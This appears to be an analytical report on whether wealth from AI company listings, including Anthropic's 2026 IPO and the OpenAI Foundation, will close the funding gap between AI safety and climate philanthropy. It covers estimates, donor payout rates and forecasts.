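# Whether AI-derived wealth will close the gap between AI safety and climate philanthropy

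## The sums being compared and the size of the gap

AI safety philanthropy consists of grants and donations meant to reduce catastrophic or large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It pays for research, testing AI models, policy work and training people for these jobs. Climate philanthropy is giving by foundations and individuals to cut greenhouse gas emissions (mitigation). Climate work received between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion from donors in 2024, while AI safety received perhaps $0.6 billion in 2025. The gap is the difference between the two in a given year, measured in dollars that reach organisations doing the work. Neither sum includes spending by governments or AI companies.

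People who raise money for AI safety often cite the gap as evidence that the field is neglected. They reason that strong projects still lack funding where little money has gone, so the next dollar buys more. For example, in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy), put climate giving at about 20 times AI safety giving. Coefficient estimated that it could usually direct outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of its main backer, Good Ventures.

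The multiple alone is weak support for that, because it doesn't measure how many good projects in either field lack money. Climate fundraisers make much the same complaint. In *Funding trends 2024*, Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues (2024) stressed that mitigation received less than 2% of the world's giving in 2023. Philanthropy also plays a different part in the two fields. Worldwide investment in clean energy reached $2.2 trillion in 2025, so climate donations are small next to the money that others put in. Still, the comparison is a fair measure of what donors choose to fund, and for years they gave more to climate than to AI safety.

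Fortunes made from AI have now raised the question of whether the gap will close. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expected the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world. The $112 billion is not directly comparable with the $18.4 billion for climate, because the pledge is stock that its owners may give away over decades, while the climate figure is the amount received in a single year. Most of the disagreement about whether the gap will close is over how to convert such pledges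 into annual giving.

### What donors give to climate

The climate figures come from the ClimateWorks Foundation, a US nonprofit that has published yearly estimates since 2020. Its newest edition, *Funding trends 2026* (ClimateWorks, 2026), estimates that climate philanthropy totaled $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion in 2024, about 2.1% of all philanthropic giving worldwide. The range was $9.3 billion to $15.8 billion for 2023 and $7.8 billion to $12.8 billion for 2022. *Climate philanthropy report shows 'disappointing' lack of funding* (Beasley, 2023) reported that growth had stalled in 2022. From 2022 to 2024, the low end of the range rose by 50% and the high end by 44%. These growth rates are approximate because ClimateWorks revises its data between editions.

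The spread comes almost entirely from individual donors, because ClimateWorks counts foundation grants from the records of more than 90 large climate funders and from public filings but has to estimate individual giving from market research. For 2023, the researchers' midpoint was $10.5 billion, and ClimateWorks set bounds of $5 billion and $11 billion after its own checks.

The researchers' figure is close to the upper bound of the published range, which is a reason to favour the top of that range if the market research is trustworthy. Without that research, there is little evidence except the count of foundation giving, which is much more reliable. Foundations gave $1.7 billion in 2019 and $4.8 billion in 2023. *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) puts their 2024 giving at about $6 billion, up 30% on the year. Subtracting that from the 2024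 range implies that individuals gave between $5.7 billion and $12.4 billion, or half to two thirds of the total.

Two of ClimateWorks' accounting rules matter for the comparison. First, it leaves out funding for adaptation, which means helping people cope with a changed climate. That funding is much smaller and had reached $870 million a year when Holder wrote *Global philanthropic funding for climate adaptation more than doubles to $870m*. Second, it counts a large pledge only once money starts to flow, and then year by year, a rule that AI safety totals don't follow. Esmaeili and colleagues explain that if a donor promises $50 million over ten years, ClimateWorks records $5 million a year. If it doesn't know how long a grant lasts, it records the whole sum in the first year.

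### What donors give to AI safety

No organisation tracks AI safety philanthropy quite as ClimateWorks tracks climate philanthropy. The closest equivalent is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list kept by Manifund, an online platform for funding projects in public, and last updated on 1 November 2026. It lists 13 funders, including Manifund, with the amount each is expected to donate in 2026 and, for all but two, the amount donated in 2025. The compiler used grant databases, funders' blog posts, job advertisements and some private communications, and describes many of the numbers as best guesses. Manifund gives no total, but the listed amounts add up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

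Coefficient accounts for $409 million of the 2025 sum. Manifund reached that figure by adding two of Coefficient's funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks ($85 million), so a little of it may have gone to risks other than AI. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a lower figure of $351 million for the organisation's 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Using that figure would lower the 2025 total to about $0.51 billion, which hardly changes the gap.

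The other errors are also modest, and some make the total too high while others make it too low. Some money is counted twice because funders on the list give through one another. Coefficient, for example, supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, and several funders back Lightcone Commons, a new joint grant round. Manifund judges that this double counting does not change the overall sums much. The rows also omit the Future of Life Institute, an older AI safety nonprofit that listed $7 million of grants for 2025; Halcyon Futures, which starts and funds new organisations; and gifts that individuals make directly to safety groups. ClimateWorks tries to estimate such gifts for climate, but nobody has done so for AI safety.

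The 2026 figure is softer, and most of the softness lies in three rows that together supply $1.45 billion of the $1.85 billion.

- Coefficient's row is $1 billion. Coefficient Giving says it is on track to commit more than that to AI safety this year, and in August alone it committed $352 million, as much as in the whole of 2025. But these are commitments, and several run for years: more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress.
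- The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is down for $250 million. This is Manifund's estimate. The Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", its name for preparing society for AI's risks, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. The programme also takes in biological defences and AI's effects on young people, so it is broader than AI safety.
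- Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, is down for $200 million. That was a target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken offline; in 2025 it directed about $60 million to the field.

The 2026 total is about $1.3 billion when counted in a way closer to ClimateWorks' method. This figure leaves out the OpenAI Foundation's unlisted grants and spreads Coefficient's commitments evenly over two years. Coefficient's $1 billion then becomes about $0.7 billion, which is half of its 2026 commitments plus half of its 2025 commitments. The calculation assumes that Coefficient's grants last two years on average, in line with the grants whose length it has disclosed.

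One estimate is much lower. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026), a spreadsheet model of future funding, uses a 2025 baseline of $0.22 billion for "strict AI safety". Coefficient alone committed much more than that in 2025, so the figure can be right only if the field is defined more narrowly than Coefficient, the largest funder, defines it. How narrowly to define the field is disputed, and the definition matters more for the new money than for the old. The figure looks too low as a total for 2025, but it serves as a floor.

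All these estimates show that the field has grown very fast. Coefficient's commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and should pass $1 billion in 2026. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a forum post that tallied the whole field, counted only $111 million for 2024, about a fifth of it from the US government and AI companies. The post attributed $64 million to Coefficient, far less than the organisation's own figure, so its total is not directly comparable with Manifund's.

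The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a version of the list posted to the forum LessWrong, noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in many new funders. Nearly half of the expected rise in funding between 2025 and 2026 comes from one of these established funders, Coefficient, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. So the gap began to narrow before the staff of newly listed AI companies had given much.

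Manifund's *Trace*, a database of grants opened in August 2026, covers a longer period. *Announcing Trace* put the AI safety funding in the database at $2.8 billion, and by November additions had raised that to $3.5 billion, with dated grants going back to 2007. The total is only a rough guide, because software assigned most of the cause labels and Manifund guessed the totals of funders that do not report. Still, two decades of recorded AI safety funding add up to less than a third of the lowest estimate for one year of climate giving.

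### The ratio

The table divides climate giving in 2024, the latest year with data, by each of the AI safety estimates.

| AI safety estimate | Sum | All climate giving ($11.7–18.4bn) | Foundation climate giving ($6bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Chuzeville's strict baseline | $0.22bn | 53 to 84 times | 27 times |
| 2025, sum of Manifund's rows | $0.57bn | 21 to 32 times | 11 times |
| 2026, the same rows, reduced as above | $1.3bn | 9 to 14 times | 5 times |
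| 2026, sum of Manifund's rows | $1.85bn | 6 to 10 times | 3 times |

In 2025, donors gave at least 20 times as much to climate as to AI safety, and possibly 80 times as much. For 2026, the multiple is likely to be between 6 and 14. Both comparisons use climate giving from 2024, so they slightly understate the gap if climate giving has grown since then, as ClimateWorks' early indications suggest it may have.

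Coefficient got its multiple of 20 by comparing climate giving of $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023 with AI safety giving in 2024, which implies that AI safety received between $450 million and $750 million that year. Coefficient's own commitments in 2024 were $168 million. Adding the other philanthropic funders in the forum post's tally brings the total to about $190 million. Although that tally missed some funders, the true multiple for 2024 was probably nearer 60 than 20. People still quote the multiple of 20, but it fits 2025 better than 2024 and is already out of date for 2026.

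Between 2025 and 2026, the ratio of climate to AI safety giving falls by more than half on either version of the 2026 sum, but the gap in dollars barely changes. It was $11–18 billion in 2025 and is $10–17 billion in 2026. AI safety giving roughly triples, from $0.57 billion to $1.85 billion, but that increase covers only about a tenth of the distance to the low climate estimate.

### What would count as closing the gap

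Forecasters who agree on the sums can still disagree about whether the gap will close, because "closing" has several meanings, which three tests can distinguish.

To match all climate giving, AI safety grants in a year would have to reach at least $11.7 billion, and $18.4 billion to be sure. This is the plain reading of the question, but the comparison is uneven because the climate total includes an estimate of gifts from ordinary donors, while the AI safety total covers only known funders.

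To match climate philanthropy's foundation giving alone, AI safety would need about $6 billion. The two sums are more alike in this comparison because both consist mostly of recorded grants. They still differ somewhat, since Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn has long financed, pass on money from rich individuals, and ClimateWorks might class some of that as individual giving. But this target does not have a $6.7 billion range of uncertainty, so it is the better test of whether professional funders now give AI safety the same weight as climate.

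**One-year and lasting matches.** Either target can be met one year and missed the next. A few very large grants signed in the same year, and counted in full at signing, could raise AI safety giving to a level it does not sustain. A lasting match means that AI safety giving stays level with climate giving for, say, five years in a row, during which the target may rise. The difference matters most to the groups that receive the money, because they cannot hire permanent staff with only one good year of funding.

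### From a pledge to a grant

An example shows why a headline pledge and a year's grants differ so much. When an Anthropic employee promises $1 million of her stock to charity, the money is at first only *pledged*. She may be able to withdraw the promise, and its value moves with the share price, so if the stock falls by 40%, the gift does too. She also has to wait, because a listing is followed by a lockup, a period when insiders may not sell or transfer most of their shares. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of theirs until spring 2027. This example excludes any stock Anthropic may add under its equity match, a programme that tops up employees' pledges.

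When the lockup ends, she moves the shares into a donor-advised fund (DAF), a charitable account that gives her the tax deduction immediately and lets her recommend grants later. The money is now *committed*, meaning she cannot take it back. But no working charity has received any of it, and because a DAF has no minimum yearly payout, the $1 million could stay there for a long time.

Only when she recommends a grant and the money reaches an organisation is it *granted*, and only then does it count towards the gap. The share of the pool that goes out in a year is the payout rate. If hers is 10%, she grants $100,000 in the first year. She cares about several causes and sends a fifth of that to AI safety, which makes her safety share 20%. The pledge of $1 million has turned into $20,000 of AI safety philanthropy. In general:

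yearly AI safety grants = committed pool × payout rate × safety share

The two rates in the example are invented, but the formula works for a pool of any size. At those rates, matching foundation climate giving would take a committed pool of $300 billion, and matching even the low estimate of all climate giving would take $585 billion. The Anthropic co-founders' $112 billion, if all of it were in charitable accounts today, would yield about $2.2 billion a year for AI safety. If both rates doubled, the same pool would yield nearly $9 billion a year, which is more than foundation climate giving but less than the low estimate of all climate giving. The pool would also pay out a fifth of its value every year, so it could not sustain that level of giving unless the stock kept rising steeply.

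## The main forecasts and where they disagree

Most public forecasts of AI philanthropy go back to one calculation, which Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, posted online in May 2026. She multiplied a charitable pool by a payout rate and got $37 billion a year, perhaps rising to $100 billion. These figures cover giving to all causes, and Ransohoff did not estimate what share would go to AI safety. Neither did Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, when he endorsed her arithmetic with some caveats.

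The responses express four main views. Some people agree that the money will be vast and will move quickly. Sceptics expect donors to keep most of it for decades, or permanently. Others think donors will give, but mainly to health, poverty, jobs, animals or local charities. And some doubt that there are enough organisations to spend it well, which is a particular worry for a field as small as AI safety. People can hold more than one of these views, as Ransohoff does.

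### A vast sum, given fast

*The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) counts three pools of wealth, using valuations at the time. The first two waves came from the industrial fortunes of the late nineteenth century and the internet fortunes of recent decades.

| Pool | How Ransohoff got there | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI, valued at $850bn | $220bn |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of a 13% stake in Anthropic, valued at $900bn | $90bn |
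| Anthropic employees | An older estimate of their donor-advised funds, scaled up | $60bn |
| Total pool | | $370bn |
| Yearly giving | 10% of the pool | $37bn |

The OpenAI Foundation's $220 billion is the most securely committed to charity of the three, because a nonprofit already owns the shares and the money doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise to donate. It is about 60% of the pool.

The figure for the co-founders depends on a guess about how much of Anthropic they own. Ransohoff put their combined stake at 12% to 18% and used 13%. That now looks high, because a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price implies a stake of about 9%, though the share price has since risen by more than enough to offset the smaller stake.

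The figure for employees is the roughest. Ransohoff started from someone else's estimate that employees had $20 billion to $40 billion in donor-advised funds when Anthropic was worth $350 billion. Scaling that in proportion gives $51 billion to $103 billion at a $900 billion valuation, and she chose $60 billion to be cautious.

She also calls the 10% payout rate "pretty conservative", since foundations pay out 5% to 9% of their assets a year on average and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%, but 10% is closer to a middle value. If the OpenAI Foundation and the co-founders paid out at the foundation rate and the employees at the donor-advised fund rate, the total would be $28 billion to $43 billion a year, with $37 billion near the middle.

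Reaching $100 billion would require both companies to double in value and donors to raise their payout to 15% because they were especially worried about the arrival of powerful AI. A pool of $740 billion would then yield $111 billion, which Ransohoff rounds down. She acknowledges that giving could also be lower than she forecasts. Either company could run into trouble, as the cryptocurrency exchange FTX did in 2022, when its collapse wiped out a fortune its founder had promised to charity. The listings could be delayed, or donors could spend more cautiously than she expects.

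Ransohoff calls her result "target annual spend", meaning the amount donors would like to give each year if they could find enough excellent projects. Others often wrongly quote it as a forecast of grants.

Few rich people have ever given at 10% a year, so the case for fast giving depends on what these particular donors believe. One of the best statements of that case comes from a critic of large-scale philanthropy, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, who debated Ransohoff's essay with Berger in July. Asterisk, a magazine that receives funding from Coefficient, published the transcript as *What should we do about all this AI money?* Reich reasoned that if AI ends material scarcity in ten or twenty years, charity will have much less to do afterwards, so a donor who expects this should spend now. Many of the same donors also fear a catastrophe before then, which is another reason not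 to wait. Reich said they would give quickly if they had "the courage of their convictions".

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, made a similar argument to Pollard's, that the sense of "extreme peril" around AI wealth should make its owners give more urgently than earlier donors did. But he added that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Adam Nash also expects this younger generation to give faster, and says that people working in AI are already giving. He has a business reason to be hopeful, because he runs Daffy, which provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic's staff.

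Berger thinks Ransohoff's figures are reasonable as orders of magnitude. He put the pool at perhaps $400 billion and called a 10% spending rate "not a crazy assumption". But he stressed that both numbers depend on the valuations of two volatile companies, that nobody has seen a surge like this before, and that the first few years are especially hard to predict. Spending could therefore be well above or below $40 billion a year.

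Berger also thought Ransohoff overstated the break with the past. $40 billion is less than a tenth of what Americans already give each year. It is about five times the spending of the Gates Foundation, the country's largest philanthropic spender, and roughly equal to the US government's cuts to foreign aid in 2025. Berger thought building the equivalent of five Gates Foundations would be very hard, but that the existing one sets a precedent.

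Berger's $40 billion figure relies on Ransohoff's model, so it is not a separate estimate. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked him what American philanthropy would look like after the listings, and Berger gave the figure on the condition that donors "spend as fast as Nan modeled". TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* presented it as what Berger expects, but noted that it was essentially Ransohoff's model, restated by the person whose organisation stands to gain most from it.

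Berger said Ransohoff may understate how much AI-derived wealth will change AI philanthropy, and that people should expect "historically large increases in the speed and scale of giving" in AI safety and "AI for good". This is the closest he comes to a forecast for the field, and he gives no number. In September he told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how large Coefficient would become, because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals. His prediction could come true without closing the gap with climate philanthropy. If AI safety giving tripled again from about $1.3 billion in 2026, it would still be $2 billion less than foundations gave to climate in 2024.

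Others in the profession agree about the scale but offer no figures. Stevens (2026), in *In nearly 2 decades of leading philanthropy at the Milken Institute*, calls what is coming a "tidal wave". Michael Moody, a professor of philanthropic studies at Indiana University, told AFP (*From Carnegie to Claude*, 2026) that Anthropic's plans might be one of the biggest stories ever in corporate philanthropy.

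### Slow giving, or none

Reich thinks Ransohoff's figure could be far too low, for the reason above, or far too high. It could be too high because, he said, even wealthy people who faced public campaigns to give donated only about 1% to 1.5% a year in the two earlier waves.

Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), an article from a philanthropy consultancy, is sceptical without Reich's hedge. It cites an estimate from Nick Allardice, who runs GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, that the ultra-wealthy give about 1.2% of their assets a year. It also quotes the journalist Michael Kavate, who could find only two major billionaires who had consistently spent 10% or more of their fortunes annually, MacKenzie Scott (whose money comes from Amazon) and Chuck Feeney (who made his in duty-free shops). The article sees no sign that Silicon Valley produces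 better donors than anywhere else and expects payouts to end up "closer to the floor than the ceiling". Earlier hopes for the Giving Pledge (a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth), then for donor-advised funds, and then for Scott's giving were each partly justified but exaggerated.

At 1.2% a year, Ransohoff's $370 billion would yield $4.4 billion annually for all causes. Even if all of that went to AI safety, it would be less than foundations alone gave to climate in 2024.

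Allardice's 1.2% is a share of everything a rich person owns, while Ransohoff's 10% is a share of money that its owners have already set aside or promised for charity. Someone with $10 billion who keeps $1 billion of it in a foundation and grants $120 million a year is giving 1.2% of her assets and 12% of her charitable pool. Allardice's historical rate is therefore a good guide to giving from the co-founders' shares, which are still private property, but a poor guide to giving from the OpenAI Foundation, whose money is already reserved for charity, or from shares that employees have already moved into charitable accounts.

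Reich also argues that the company running a donor-advised fund has a reason to keep money in it, because the company earns fees on whatever stays invested, and that no minimum payout forces the money out. He quoted Lyell Sakaue's statement that "philanthropic liquidity is not philanthropic generosity". Reich said financial advisers are marketing these funds to newly rich Anthropic employees, who are young, busy and unlikely to make giving a full-time job.

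Berger was less worried. His impression was that donor-advised funds pay out around 20% a year on average, well above the 5% typical of private foundations. Reich accepted an average of 15% to 20% but replied that the industry does not publish figures for each fund. Without those figures, a high average can hide a lot of idle money. If ten donors have accounts of equal size, and two empty theirs while the other eight give nothing, the payout rate is 20%. The high average is an encouraging sign for giving by AI donors, but it can't show how people with sudden and very large holdings will behave.

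The two institutional pools also have loose rules. Berger told Asterisk's audience that the OpenAI Foundation is technically a public charity, though he suspects it will eventually become a private foundation and have to pay out 5% a year. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, which is less than half a percent of Ransohoff's $220 billion. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which the company announced after Ransohoff wrote, will be a limited liability company rather than a foundation, with no required payout and no duty to file public tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told AFP that with this structure "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary".

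Some sceptics also doubt that donors will keep their pledges. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* calls the whole forecast speculative and questions whether founders and employees will honour promises they made before the listings. Writing for the Mulago Foundation in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, Hughes-Smith (2026) would not "bet the farm" on Ransohoff's numbers, given the record of the Giving Pledge. Both still expect a great deal of new money, but they disagree with Ransohoff about how much.

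Applying a suitable rate to each pool gives a total between the two sides' forecasts. Suppose that each year the co-founders give 1.2% of their whole fortune, the OpenAI Foundation pays out 5%, and the employees' accounts pay out 5% to 20%. At Ransohoff's valuations, the total would be $15 billion to $24 billion a year, roughly half her estimate and several times what a flat 1.2% would produce. If the OpenAI Foundation instead stayed at $1 billion a year, the total would be $5 billion to $14 billion. In this calculation, the decisions of the foundation's board matter more than the habits of billionaires, which sceptics mostly focus on.

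### Money for other causes

Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money does the most good. Its main causes include AI safety, global health and animal welfare. People often take these ties as a sign that AI safety will be well funded, but advocates for the other two causes also expect money.

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writings influenced many of these donors, told Pollard that this was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who directs the Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy and thinks midsize donors will play a disproportionately large part. Neither remark is strong evidence about where the money will go, because Singer was expressing a hope more than a forecast and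 Shorb's organisation stands to benefit.

The actions of large institutions are better evidence. According to Associated Press (2026), the OpenAI Foundation put OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba in charge of AI resilience. It also hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead grants for life sciences and health, so the safety-related programme will share the budget with at least one other large programme.

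Anthropic has said even less to encourage AI safety groups. Olson reports that the company named work on AI's labour-market effects as one possible use of its Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic has already committed $200 million to studying and addressing those effects, and says that "bolder approaches may be needed". Much of its AI safety research will continue inside the company and so will not count as philanthropy.

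US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that one or more of the co-founders would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children that is unrelated to AI safety or climate.

Coefficient has funded AI safety for about a decade. TNW reports that about half of the $2 billion it expects to give away in 2026 is for global health charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ones. ICTworks, a site about technology in development work, points out that this amount matches Coefficient's giving to all causes in 2025, its record year. The money pays for malaria drugs, bed nets, vitamin A and incentives for vaccination, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa.

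To put half its budget into global health, Coefficient halved the benefit per dollar that it requires of a grant in that area. It expects AI wealth to bring in much larger sums from other donors later, and it wants charities to grow now so that they can absorb them. Coefficient describes the increase as a one-off surge, so global health's share may be smaller in later years. Still, if a funder this convinced of the dangers of AI puts half its budget into health, it would be surprising if a mixed group of new donors put most of theirs into AI safety.

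Many people are also trying to influence where the money goes. The Center for Global Development, a development think tank, has a series called *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, which includes a piece titled "We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively" and another that proposes developing and distributing new vaccines for the diseases of the poorest countries. In *AI’s new millionaires want to disrupt philanthropy*, Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz (2026), who both have roles at the local nonprofit JVS Bay Area, want AI donors to fund existing groups. Reich suggested GiveDirectly as a default for undecided donors, along with journalism and universities. These are recommendations rather than forecasts, but they mean that AI safety will have to compete for donors' attention.

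Berger expects the new donors to defer to existing organisations such as Coefficient "well under 50 percent" of the time. He estimates that roughly half the money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which he expects to make its own choices. Of the individual donors, he thinks some will listen to Coefficient occasionally and others not at all.

However, AI safety doesn't need most of the money to close the gap with foundation climate giving. If Ransohoff's $37 billion a year materialised, 16% of it would match what foundations give to climate. This camp could be right about where most of the money goes, with five sixths going to health, jobs and animals, and the gap would still close if the rest went to AI safety.

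### More than AI safety can use

Ransohoff wrote her essay mainly to warn about a shortage of organisations. She rounds the $37 billion up to $50 billion a year, which would cover the annual budgets of about six Gates Foundations, 100 GiveWells, or 5,000 copies of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that spends about $10 million a year. She says the world is "orders of magnitude off" from having enough organisations of the kind these donors admire.

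She thinks American charities, which already handle about $600 billion a year, could take another $50 billion without much trouble. But she worries that donors will not find $50 billion worth of projects they consider compelling, in which case "the dollars won't get spent". This limit comes partly from donors' own tastes, and they could loosen it by being less choosy.

Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, an organisation that matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and "not an automatic step". Hughes-Smith calls this "the absorption problem". Both were talking about philanthropy in general, but the concern is greater for AI safety because the field is so small. In November 2025, Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety group. That was a large grant for the field, and matching foundation climate giving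 would take more than 160 grants of that size every year.

Berger told Smith that the AI safety institutes set up by governments in the US, the UK and elsewhere have "had a hard time keeping and retaining staff". Berger took this as a reason for donors to do more, since philanthropy can build up expertise before governments are ready to regulate. But whether more donations would help depends on why the institutes struggle, which Berger's remark doesn't establish. If few people can do the work, more donations would mostly raise the pay of the same specialists, but if the problem is government pay and hiring rules, donors could get around it.

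Funders also need staff to give money away. Reich said that wealthy donors in Silicon Valley want to be effective, to give everything away in their lifetimes and to avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. Coefficient has about 180 staff to give away $2 billion this year. By Reich's rough count, the Gates Foundation has one or two thousand to give away about $9 billion. At those ratios, giving away $6 billion a year for AI safety would take about 500 to 1,300 people. Reich proposes that donors pool their money in organisations like Coefficient, but Berger doesn't expect most donors to do so.

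Charities can prepare for growth before the money comes. GiveDirectly's payments reach people through mobile phones, so this year it secured investment to build a supply chain for many more phones at about $15 each. Coefficient is also spending faster across its causes now, partly to build organisations that can absorb more money later. The recent growth of its AI safety commitments is some evidence against a fixed ceiling on how much the field can absorb. But a commitment only shows that a funder found a group to promise money to, and it will take a year or two to see whether these groups can hire well enough to spend it.

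Global health can absorb new money more easily than AI safety can. Writers at the Center for Global Development think new donors could spend tens of billions of dollars on proven interventions such as bed nets and treatment for severe malnutrition. Donors can buy these in bulk, whereas AI safety funding mostly pays for researchers and policy specialists, who take years to train. If good AI safety projects are scarce, donors can give to causes that are ready for the money instead of leaving it idle.

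### The cruxes

The table shows the share of the new giving that AI safety would need to receive to match climate philanthropy in 2024. It uses May 2026 valuations and does not count the funding AI safety already receives.

| View of yearly giving | Sum, all causes | Share needed to match foundation climate giving ($6bn) | Share needed to match all climate giving ($11.7–18.4bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
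| 1.2% of the whole pool | $4.4bn | over 100% | over 100% |
| A separate rate for each pool | $15–24bn | 25% to 40% | 49% to over 100% |
| Ransohoff's main estimate | $37bn | 16% | 32% to 50% |
| Ransohoff's high case | $100bn | 6% | 12% to 18% |

In the high case, the gap would probably close even if donors had little interest in AI safety, while at a flat 1.2% it would probably stay open whatever donors care about. Between those extremes, the answer depends on five questions.

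1. How large is the pool? Most of it is stock in two companies, and the value can move very fast. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's valuation had gone from $4.1 billion in spring 2023 to $350 billion; by the November listing it was $1.5 trillion. It could fall as quickly. TNW points out that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then shrink along with their share prices. It also matters how much of the pool is committed and how much is only pledged.

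2. What will the payout rate be? Ransohoff and the sceptics are almost a factor of ten apart, and part of that comes from measuring against different totals. The real disagreement is over whether donors who expect AI to transform the world within a decade or two will act on that belief, and over how much the OpenAI Foundation will choose to spend.

3. What will the safety share be? This is the least studied of the five, although on Ransohoff's main estimate it decides the outcome. Berger expects very large growth in AI safety giving, while the plans that Anthropic has announced for its fund point towards jobs. The answer also depends on how much of AI resilience counts as AI safety.

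4. How much can AI safety groups absorb? A low ceiling would make the size of the pool almost irrelevant in the first few years, because donors would either wait or fund something else. The people who worry about this disagree with Berger less about the present than about how quickly money can create new organisations and train the people to run them.

5. What will happen to climate giving? The target is moving. If foundation giving to climate grew by 10% a year from its 2024 level, it would reach about $10.6 billion in 2030; if it kept growing at the 30% of its latest year, it would reach $29 billion. It could also stall, as climate giving did in 2022. And some AI donors will presumably give to climate themselves, which would raise the sum that AI safety has to match.

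## How much Anthropic stock is pledged to charity, and when it can be given

In May 2026, Ransohoff estimated Anthropic's part of the charitable pool at $150 billion, counting the seven co-founders and the employees. At the 23 November closing price of $87.64 a share, their pledges were worth about $189 billion, including the stock Anthropic adds to employees' pledges. A company fund created since her estimate adds $74 billion, bringing the total to about $263 billion, which is more than her figure for the OpenAI Foundation. Almost all of this is still stock that no working charity has received. The co-founders, whose pledges make up 45% of the total, are legally free to change their minds.

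### The listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 it had suggested to investors, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which includes shares it has promised but not yet issued, such as those for employees' stock options. The stock opened at $111.50 the next day, closed at $97.17, and fell to $87.64 by the end of its third day of trading.

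Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares in the offering, including 147 million that the underwriting banks had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026). It also sold stock privately to buyers including Google. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after costs. That money belongs to the company and is not part of the charitable pool. The listing matters to charities because it gave the stock a public price, created a market where donors and charities can sell it, and started the lockup periods.

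The pool's value is unstable because it depends on the public share price. The promises cover about 3 billion shares, so each $1 change in the price changes the pool's value by about $3 billion. Between the first trade and the close on 23 November, the pool's value fell by about $72 billion, almost four times the high estimate of a year's climate giving.

### The Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Canelakes found that the registration statement Anthropic filed eight days later lists the contribution as 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the fully diluted total on 30 June.

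The board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% that its value rises above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 listing price. If so, the board could make the first addition at about $124.50 a share, 42% above the price on 23 November. At that price, the addition would be worth more than $40 billion.

The board doesn't have to make these additions. Directors at most companies would be reluctant to, because issuing stock to a charitable fund leaves every other shareholder with a smaller share of the company. But according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public purpose alongside shareholders'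 returns. Both facts make the additions more likely than they would be at other companies, but they matter only if the stock rises a long way.

Anthropic chose a limited liability company (LLC), which it owns outright, over a tax-exempt charity so that it could move between different kinds of giving. It might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. An LLC could easily send cash to workers who had lost their jobs to AI but weren't poor, which would be hard for a US charity. The only firm restriction Anthropic announced is that the LLC's stock won't fund lobbying or political giving in any country. That would rule out paying groups to lobby for AI laws, though presumably not grants for AI policy research.

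Canelakes reports that Anthropic hasn't announced when the fund will pay out money, but has promised to explain within months how it will govern the fund and which valuations would allow additions. The fund isn't subject to the 5% minimum annual payout for private foundations, and it could grant nothing for years without breaking any rule Anthropic has announced. If it did pay out 5% a year, it would grant about $3.7 billion annually across all causes, nearly twice what Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026.

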